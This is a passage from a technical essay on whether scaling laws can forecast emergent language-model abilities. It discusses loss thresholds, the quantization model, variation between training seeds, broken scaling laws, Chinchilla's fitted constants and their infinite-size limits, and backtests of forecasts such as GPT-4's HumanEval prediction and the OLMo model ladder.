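People who use models mostly care about the all-or-nothing score, because a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for actual mastery of the task, not only about its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score may depend on human preferences. These points don't undermine their advice about extrapolating p, but they mean that a useful ability can arrive abruptly even when p rises smoothly.

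A more serious weakness is that the smoothness was visible only in hindsight. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They showed that the results resembled their formula, which is a weaker test than fitting the smaller models and predicting the largest. Smooth loss had not helped Wei and colleagues predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

Some jumps also seem to remain when performance is scored differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites discontinuities in modular arithmetic, questions on the periodic table and translation into the phonetic alphabet. It also questions the "emergence score" used in the BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10 = 8.5, below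 the cutoff for a possible emergent ability, even though the last step is 70 points. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which a harsh scoring rule could not have produced.

None of this contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote that some published jumps appear to be artefacts and explicitly did not rule out real ones.

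### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) accepted that abilities can jump but did not attribute the jumps to model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Plotted against loss, the three models' scores on 12 tests fell on the same curves, which supports Finnveden's assumption that models with equal losses do equally well.

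Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on these four tests. Yet even the 1.5-billion-parameter model got past chance once it had trained on enough text. A forecaster who looked only at size would have wrongly concluded from the 28 models that models this small can't beat chance on these tests.

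To test the artefact explanation, MMLU and C-Eval were rescored by the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. This is good evidence that the threshold on those two tests is not purely an artefact. The two mathematics tests were not rescored, so p^k may still explain the thresholds there.

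The theory gives a formula for the size at which an ability appears, for a fixed amount of training text:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here η is the threshold loss, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are constants from the fitted scaling law. The required size depends on the difference between η and L∞, so when they are close, a small error in either can change the predicted size by a large factor. If the difference could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the required size is uncertain by a factor of 27 when α is 1/3 and 59,000 when α is 0.1. If η is below L∞, no size is enough without more or better text.

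The larger obstacle to forecasting at untrainable sizes is that researchers learn the loss threshold η by observing a model cross it. They can then work out which other combinations of model size and amount of training text would also cross it. For an ability that no model has shown, the theory implies only that the threshold, if there is one, is below the lowest loss reached so far. Du and colleagues say that new tipping points at larger scales are not guaranteed.

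Thresholds also transfer badly between training recipes. Loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 on one company's data is not equivalent to 2.2 on another's. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared set of texts and correcting for vocabulary.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in a much smaller experiment. Models of different sizes had nearly the same loss when they learned to resume a sequence they had seen earlier, although the larger models needed fewer training examples to reach that point. One very small model was an exception in one comparison, which suggests that loss may not capture every effect of model size.

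### Discrete skills and smooth curves

A model's loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each individual skill suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A skill might be a fact, a grammatical rule or a procedure for adding numbers. Some skills help with many more predictions than others, and an efficient model learns the most useful first.

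The smooth curve then follows from one further assumption, that the frequency of the skills obeys a power law. If the skills are ranked from most to least common, the k-th helps on a share of the text proportional to

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

(p_k here is a frequency, unrelated to the p of the scoring argument.) A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly wherever it would need one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the skills it lacks gives

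L(n) − L∞ ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^−α

If each skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/c skills, so its loss above the floor falls as N^−α. Loss then follows an ordinary scaling law even though models gain each skill all at once.

The theory also predicts how much data a model needs to learn a rare skill. Suppose a model must train on τ examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of D samples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the model needs D = τ/p_k samples. If τ is 1,000 and one sample in a million uses the skill, the model needs a billion samples. If a developer adds material that makes the skill 100 times as common, the model needs only 10 million. The skill also moves up the ranking, so a smaller model has room for it. The threshold therefore depends on both the skill and the training data, and there is no fixed parameter count at which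 a skill appears. This fits the earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that extra training on mathematics exercises improved performance as much as a 130-fold increase in model size.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They trained small networks on a mix of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to tell whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The average loss fell smoothly as they added neurons or data, while individual subtasks went from unlearned to learned at fairly definite scales.

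The pattern was less clear in real language, where they measured the loss of Pythia, a family of open models, on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They interpret this as several skills that each help with the same token. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because assuming enough skills can explain almost any steadily falling curve. The average loss of the first six models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, and they left out the seventh and largest because it did not fit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps, and offers an alternative in which the two exponents are equal.

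The quantization model turns a forecast of loss at an untried size into a forecast of how many skills a model of that size will have. With the Pythia exponent, a tenfold increase in size brings ten times as many skills but reduces the loss above the floor by only 17%. Models can therefore gain many skills with size even where the loss curve is almost flat. But the curve doesn't show which skills come next. To predict that, a forecaster would need to know how often each skill comes up in the training text and how much capacity it takes. A model can't do a task that requires several skills together until it has learned the rarest of them.

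### Variation between training runs

Even in the artificial experiment, results were noisier when Michaud and colleagues varied the size of the network than when they varied the data. They suspected that the random starting values of the parameters influenced which skills a network learned. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about this randomness. Each training run has a random seed, a number that fixes its starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Researchers normally train one model per size, so they cannot tell a lucky run from a typical one.

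Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At the smallest sizes, every run failed. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (a measure of width), the runs split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. As size increased further, the share of runs in the successful cluster rose gradually, but the most common result jumped when that cluster became the majority. On a related counting task, with the same data and settings, one seed produced a sharp jump across sizes and another produced nearly a straight line.

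Scoring each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, still produced the two clusters. So the difference between runs was real, and the artefact explanation does not account for it.

Repeating this with large models would take too much compute, so they approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the final layers with random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the half-billion-parameter copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it did not give valid answers, and the other scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter copies scored around or above 25%. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the copies shared nearly all their earlier training and much of the difference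 between the groups came from whether they had learned the answer format. If learning the format also drives progress on MMLU in ordinary training, it could account for part of the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on that test. However, Du and colleagues saw no threshold on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

A forecast based on this theory should give the probability that a run succeeds and the score it would get if it did. If a run at some size has a 30% chance of success, and successful runs score 80% while failures score 5%, the average is 27.5%. But a developer who can afford only one enormous run gets either about 80% or about 5%. The average can also fall while successful runs improve, as it did over some ranges of size in the counting task.

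The theory also weakens claims that an ability requires a certain size. If one in ten training runs at a smaller size would succeed, a developer who trains only one model will most likely conclude that the size is too small. The developer would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. The smallest size that can learn the task may therefore be well below the size at which researchers first notice the ability. Below that smallest size, however, every run fails, so the share of successes stays at zero and is as flat as any other score.

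### Sharp bends beyond the data

Each theory looks for something that changes gradually underneath the flat score. A forecaster without such a quantity has only the curve itself. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that a curve cannot reveal a sharp bend much beyond its last measured point. They describe scaling with power laws joined at bends, which they call breaks. With one break, the formula is

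y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error or loss and x is the quantity that increases, such as parameters or training examples. The constant a is the floor and b sets the height of the curve. On a graph with logarithmic axes and the floor subtracted, the curve falls with slope c₀ until x approaches d, and after that with slope c₀ + c₁. A small f makes the bend sharp.

The formula describes past curves well, and in a comparison of five formulas it gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks. To find its limits, Caballero and colleagues trained a small Transformer on four-digit addition with different numbers of training examples, averaging over more than 1,000 seeds for each number. The curve bent at about 415 examples, and they could predict the rest only if the fit included runs with at least 720. They then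 simulated the same curve without noise, as though they had averaged over infinitely many runs, and still needed points up to about 415 to predict the rest.

The word "cannot" holds in practice, though not in principle, for anyone who fits a curve to one score. Take the formula with c₁ = 2 and a floor of zero. With a gentle bend (f = 1), the curve at one-tenth of the bend's scale is already 17% below the straight line, which is easy to notice. With a sharp bend (f = 0.1), the difference is 0.02% at half the bend's scale and two parts in 100 billion at one-tenth. The bend always leaves some trace, so a researcher with perfect measurements and certainty about the formula could locate it. But someone measuring an error rate of around 50% would need about 26 million test problems just to bring the sampling error down to 0.02%, and 2.5 × 10^21 to match the difference at one-tenth of the scale.

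If the bend in a performance curve comes from scoring, measuring p, the probability that the model gets each step right, removes it. This requires someone to identify the relevant steps in advance, and p must not have a bend of its own, as the probability of the right answer on MMLU seems to have had. If the bend comes from a loss threshold, researchers may be able to cross the threshold by training a smaller model on far more text, and then predict where larger models will cross it. That works only for losses that somebody can afford to reach.

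Under the quantization model, researchers could train small models on text in which a rare skill is common, measure how many examples and parameters it takes to learn, and then calculate when a model would learn it from ordinary text. This assumes that the skill takes the same number of examples and parameters in both settings and does not depend on other skills that small models lack. If emergence depends on chance differences between training runs, researchers could train many small models to estimate how often the skill is learned, which a single run can't show. This works only if the models are large enough to learn the skill at all. A different way to find rare successes is to sample one trained model many times.

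*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to cover model size, data, training steps and other settings together. It predicted later performance on a version of the odd-or-even task where neither loss nor error visibly improves for the first few hundred training steps. As in 2022, the method is limited because some of the fitted runs have to lie close to each bend. But a run can now get close through more data or longer training, as well as greater size.

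A forecaster can also make assumptions about the bends themselves. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) replaces the single best curve with a range of possible curves, starting from a prior, a judgement about which shapes are likely before seeing the data. This makes the forecast more honest because it can include the chance of a bend that the data do not show. Far beyond the data, though, the forecast depends mostly on the prior. For a tenfold increase in size, a forecaster could base the prior on how often curves for other tasks have bent, but no task has such a record over the 26 tenfold increases in the MATH forecast.

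## What scaling laws say about infinitely large models

The longest extrapolation anyone can make from a scaling law is to set N, the number of parameters, to infinity. It is also the easiest to calculate. In the loss law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the size penalty A/N^α shrinks to nothing, which leaves

L(∞, D) = E + B/D^β

where E is the floor that comes from the unpredictability of text, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. An infinitely large model would therefore still have a loss above the floor, and only more text could lower it.

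### Chinchilla with infinitely many parameters

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

For an infinitely large model trained on the same text, the middle term is zero, so the predicted loss is 1.85. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right token would be about 14.4% for Chinchilla and 15.7% for the infinite model.

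A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters would capture 54% of this gain, and one with 10^16 parameters, the size in Cobbe and colleagues' forecast, would capture 98%. On 1.4 trillion tokens, models with 10^16 and 10^35 parameters would differ in loss by only about 0.0015. An infinitely large model trained on that much text would reach a loss of 1.85, but so would a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens. Meituan has already trained a model on nearly twice that many tokens.

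These constants turned out to be wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point, and fitted the law again. They traced the mistakes to excessive rounding of the constants and to a fitting program that stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The original paper's confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another set of constants, fitted to 217 runs of less than 10^21 FLOP each. The table applies each set to Chinchilla's parameters and tokens.

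| Constants | Floor (E) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss with 70 billion parameters | Loss with infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1.853 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | 1.836 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1.892 |
| 2026 refit | 1.905 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 2.023 | 1.943 |

In all four fits, infinite size would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.08. But the predicted loss at infinite size ranges from 1.84 to 1.94, a spread wider than the gain, even though all four fits describe the same set of experiments. The infinite model in the bottom row even has a slightly higher loss than the finite model in the top row.

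The fits also differ on whether limited text or limited parameters raises Chinchilla's loss more. With the published constants, limited text adds about twice as much to the loss as limited parameters, but in the 2026 refit it adds half as much. Under the 2024 re-estimate, no amount of text would let a 70-billion-parameter model match the infinitely large one.

With the published, rounded constants, Chinchilla has a slightly lower predicted loss than an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens, the amount of text that GPT-3 used (1.937 against 1.941). With the re-estimated constants, the infinite model has the lower loss (1.949 against 1.974). Undoing the rounding is enough to reverse the order. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, the web summary of the re-estimate, lists several later analyses that relied on the old constants, including *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular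 essay on whether developers were running out of data.

The calculation is also doubtful because the formula fits worst for models with very little text per parameter, and an infinitely large model has zero tokens per parameter. Five of the reconstructed runs had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain this and left the five out of their fit.

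### Where the 2020 laws contradict each other

The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 imply that an infinitely large model with unlimited text would reach a loss of zero, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trends had to level off, and they worked out a model size by which the laws must fail.

Their compute law says that, with the best use of compute, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.050. Their data law gives the lowest loss that D tokens allow at any model size:

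L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Under the split that Kaplan and colleagues recommend, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.26, so the loss can fall only as about C^−0.03 under the data law. The compute law predicts a faster fall, so at some point its predicted loss is lower than the data law allows. They estimate that this happens at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens, 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7.

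They said these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction because the two curves meet at a shallow angle. Repeating the calculation with the rounded constants in their paper gives about 6 × 10^12 parameters and ten times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the entropy of text per token. The conjecture has not held up as a forecast of where Transformers would stop improving. Models kept improving long after developers had passed the crossing, though better training recipes account for part of that. Grok 4's training run used nearly 600 times the compute at the crossing.

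Hoffmann and colleagues removed the contradiction by fitting one formula with a floor and using it to derive the best split between model size and text. Under that split, the amount of text grows about as fast as the model, so the data term shrinks along with the model-size term. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the earlier split to extrapolation from the early part of training runs, which favoured large models trained for too few steps. The newer floor of 1.69 is close to the old 1.7, but the two groups used different text and tokenized it differently, so the agreement means little. The newer law was not final either. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest.

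### Infinite size as a yardstick

A fitted limit can still be useful for comparing training recipes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best model when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. They chose this question because training compute grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%. They fixed the training set at 200 million tokens and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

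With the standard recipe, the loss did not keep falling toward a limit as models grew, so a law in which the loss always falls with N is wrong here. Repeating the text helped up to a point, after which the models began to memorise it and their loss on new text rose. Increasing the model size caused the same problem, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss was 3.75.

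Kim and colleagues then retuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay, which is a pull on every parameter towards zero that discourages memorising. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay. After this, the loss fell steadily with size, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The limit for an infinitely large model is 3.43. Four model sizes are not many for a formula with three constants, but the extrapolation is shorter than it sounds. The exponent is about 1, against 0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, so the size penalty shrinks quickly, and the formula puts the largest trained model only about 0.04 above the limit. Repeating the fit with three random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

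They also tried ensembling, training several models on the same text from different random seeds and averaging their outputs. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimate for a single infinitely large model. This may be because a single model tends to learn one of several useful features in the data, while models trained separately learn different ones.

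| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (measured) |
| Retuned, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure depends on a limit fitted to other fitted limits. A more trustworthy figure comes from an ensemble they actually trained, in which five models with 1.4 billion parameters each performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The advantage persisted when they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but predicting whether it would persist at trillions of tokens requires another extrapolation, by a factor of about a thousand.

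Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly and 3.32 for the ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and was still below the limit of 3.43. Even with a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher, a new model reached about 3.43.

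The loss predicted for an infinitely large model therefore applies only to the training recipe used to derive it. With a different recipe, a model with only 300 million parameters can get below the predicted limit of 3.43 on the same 200 million tokens.

### Infinite-width theory

Mathematicians study infinitely large networks because they are often easier to analyse than finite ones. They usually let the width of each layer, its number of units, go to infinity. In one such limit, the features inside the network hardly change during training, and the network behaves like kernel regression, a much simpler statistical method whose error can be calculated. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews several results for simplified models of this kind. In these models, if the patterns in the data follow a power law, the error of an infinitely large model falls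 as a power law in the amount of data. This helps explain the shape of scaling laws, but the theorist has to assume the structure of the data, and the result doesn't predict the size at which a language model will learn to multiply.

Width theory has had more practical success with training settings. In maximal update parametrization (µP), developers adjust each layer's starting values and learning rate according to its width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by a similar amount in narrow and wide models. The best learning rate stays roughly constant as width increases, so developers can find it on a narrow model with less compute. This makes a fixed-recipe forecast more reliable, because a large model with badly chosen settings would perform worse than the curve predicts for reasons unrelated to its size. However, µP does not predict how good the resulting model will be.

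Shu and colleagues define emergent intelligence as the performance a model approaches as data, parameters and training steps all go to infinity, and scaling laws as the speed at which it approaches that limit. In their theory, the infinite model is an endless stack of layers, and the limit exists only if the later layers do not stretch the distance between two inputs. Even small stretches compound, so a thousand layers that each increased the distance by 1% would together multiply it by about 21,000. They conclude that networks built like GPT-2 have a limit and networks built like GPT-1 do not.

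Wei and colleagues define emergence differently, as an ability appearing at some finite size. A proof that a limit exists shows that models converge as they grow, but it doesn't show which tasks the limiting model can do or how large a finite model must be to do them.

### What each reduction in loss costs

Lowering the loss takes enormous amounts of compute long before models become infinitely large. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, inverts Kaplan and colleagues' compute law to find how much. If the loss L falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, then the compute needed grows as the 20th power of 1/L. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, and even a 10% reduction takes about eight times as much. Ord argues that the laws are impressively smooth but describe poor scaling. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times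 as much compute as the model before, which by this law lowers the loss by only 19%.

The factor of a million depends on measuring loss from zero, a level that no model can reach. A developer who splits compute well between parameters and text needs about 50 times as much compute to halve the distance to the floor under the 2024 re-estimate, or about 90 times as much with the published constants. By that measure, each new GPT model roughly halved the avoidable part of the loss. Ord argues that the law of Hoffmann and colleagues implies even poorer returns to compute. He is right about total loss, because near the floor no amount of compute will reduce it by another 10%.

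Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding a string of random tokens to every training text. The average loss would rise, because random tokens can't be predicted, but the models would be no less able. The distance from the floor would then be the more meaningful measure, and a small reduction in that distance might represent a large gain in quality. Ord similarly allows that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than its technical measures.

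### Why a loss limit is not a capability limit

The 0.08 difference in loss between Chinchilla and an infinitely large model could include many important new skills, because loss is an average over all tokens and an important skill may affect very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by only 0.00046. A reduction of 0.08 could come from about 180 such skills, or from 18,000 that each matter for one token in a million. It could also come from slightly better guesses on every token, with no new skill at all. We cannot tell from the loss law which of these would happen.

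The limit also applies to only one mix of text. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the usual settings, its score on the MATH competition problems rose from 6.9% to 14.4%. An ensemble trained on the same tokens with better settings reached 23.5%. A law fitted to general web text would not have predicted these gains.

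People can also improve a model's performance without changing its loss, as Google's researchers did by taking a majority vote over Minerva's answers.

A loss limit can rule out an ability only if the ability has a loss threshold, like those Du and colleagues found, and the threshold is below the limit. A forecaster would have to know both numbers quite precisely to draw this conclusion, but even for Chinchilla, the best-studied case, the four sets of constants give limits that differ by as much as 0.11.

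## Backtests: how far ahead fitted curves have predicted correctly

Researchers can't check a forecast about an infinitely large model, but they can backtest shorter extrapolations by fitting a curve only to small models and comparing its prediction with a larger model that exists. The larger model has usually had 7 to 200 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and in one case 1,000 times. These predictions have missed by about 2 to 6 percentage points on average, mostly on tasks that the small models could already partly do. The forecast of 10^16 parameters for school mathematics extrapolates to 57,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in its fit.

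### One step or two

Most forecasters go through loss, as Finnveden did in 2020. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, train small models with the large model's recipe, varying the number of parameters N and of training tokens D. For each task they measure the loss on the text of the right answers only, and fit the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to it, with a floor E and separate penalties for limited N and limited D. They then plot accuracy against this task loss and fit an S-curve:

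accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets how steep the curve is, and a and b set where it starts and ends. To forecast a large model's performance, they use the first formula to calculate its loss from N and D, then put that loss into the second.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss. They keep the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, so that training compute C alone describes a model's scale, and fit

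−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants for each task. On multiple-choice tests they first correct for guessing, much as Finnveden did, so a score of 40% on questions with four options becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%.

If a model has a Q of 10% and one with ten times the compute has 20%, the formula predicts 32%, 46% and 58% for the next three tenfold increases in compute. It produces an S-shaped curve from only two constants. It sets no floor on error, so it predicts a perfect score on every task given enough compute. This is too optimistic for tests with mislabelled questions, so Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version with a lower ceiling.

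### The GPT-4 forecast

The longest forecast, also one of the earliest, is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted a power law much like the direct one above, except that it averaged the logarithms of the success rates on individual problems.

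That average can't include a problem that a small model never solves, because the model's success rate is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI described the results for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

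So the method worked over a factor of 1,000 for problems that much smaller models sometimes solved. It could not have been used on an emergent task, because the smaller models would have solved none of the problems and all of them would have been set aside. Krajewski and colleagues note that even within HumanEval, success on an individual problem could fall with scale while the average rose smoothly.

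OpenAI also published a case in which extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of its outcome. Scores had fallen with size among smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Averages over many tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the two-step procedure on published results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. The study estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training text, then fitted an S-curve of score against loss, holding back the models with the most compute to test the predictions. Over a tenfold increase in compute, predictions of overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, two large collections of questions, were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew over larger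 increases.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% on more than half of them, but much larger on some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The study also found that results from weak models were of little use for predicting far ahead when scores later rose steeply. It forecast that average BIG-Bench scores could pass 80%, its figure for human-level performance, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even for an average score, the cautious estimate was about eight times the central one.

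Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, went further, to 20 times the compute. They predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within a few per cent. They had chosen these tasks from a larger set because a small model already did clearly better than chance on them. Their predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate.

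Averages are easier to predict partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. Accuracy on one subject can vary quite differently from accuracy on the whole test. When Krajewski and colleagues tried to predict their models' overall MMLU accuracy from one subject at a time, accuracy on sociology explained 99% of the variation and accuracy on professional law explained none.

Averaging also hides sudden jumps on single tasks, which matter most here. If one of 17 tasks jumps from 25% to 85%, the average rises by only 3.5 points, less than the usual error in Epoch AI's test. A forecaster could predict the average well and miss the new ability completely.

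Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on past BIG-Bench results to predict scores for other combinations of model, task and number of worked examples. It explained over 95% of the variation in scores on combinations they had held back at random. But random selection mostly leaves larger and smaller models of the same family in the training data, so the network was largely interpolating between models it had seen, which is much easier than predicting scores for a model larger than any of them.

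### The model ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict performance on individual tasks further ahead. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of two models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as training the two targets. By the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The larger target had only ten times as many parameters as that model, so much of the increase in compute came from training on more text.

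These are the predictions for the larger target:

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
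| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

The average miss was 4.2 points for the larger target and 3.8 for the smaller one. Bhagia and colleagues left out two further tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on them did not rise steadily within the ladder.

Some of the good results were partly luck. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on Social IQa was 4.3% off, and the S-curve was 4.7% off even when given the true loss. These errors partly cancelled, so the final forecast missed by only 2.0%. On the two ARC tests, both errors lowered the forecast.

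The researchers also compared several methods after the targets' scores were known. Replacing the task loss with the loss on general web text reduced the average relative error over the eight tasks from 5.9% to 3.0% for the smaller target, and from 6.1% to 5.4% for the larger (the web-text averages are calculated here from their per-task errors). They still preferred the task loss because it gave better predictions on MMLU, the test they cared about most. That is a reasonable choice, but a forecaster has to choose a method before the large model exists, without its scores to compare against.

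The ARC-Easy result matters for extending such curves to enormous sizes. If N and D are both infinite, the task loss falls to its floor E, and the published constants give a score of about 79%. The fitted curve therefore implies that no model built with this recipe could score higher, however large it is or however long it trains. But the 13-billion-parameter model scored 87.2%. The constants are rounded, but they reproduce the published forecast for that model to within half a point. The ladder's ceiling is thus at least about 8 points too low, an error larger than the total improvement its formula predicts from scaling beyond 13 billion parameters.

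Bhagia and colleagues found a way to tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. On some tasks, the loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated during the last part of its training. Across ten tasks, including the two they had excluded, the size of these fluctuations correlated strongly (0.82) with the S-curve's error at the 7-billion-parameter target. Using more compute for the ladder also reduced the error on MMLU, from about 12% with 0.1% of the target's compute to 1.3% with 3.2%.

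### A jump just above the ladder

All these scores come from a multiple-choice format that suits small models. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, without listing the options together in the prompt, and count the most probable answer, after adjusting for length, as the model's choice. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to reply with a letter.

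With letters, every model in the ladder scored at chance on every task, so there was nothing to fit. The two targets also started at chance, but their scores rose rapidly on all tasks at once after about 70,000 training steps for the smaller model and 20,000 for the larger. Based on the published batch sizes, both points come to roughly 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, only about six times the compute of the largest ladder model.

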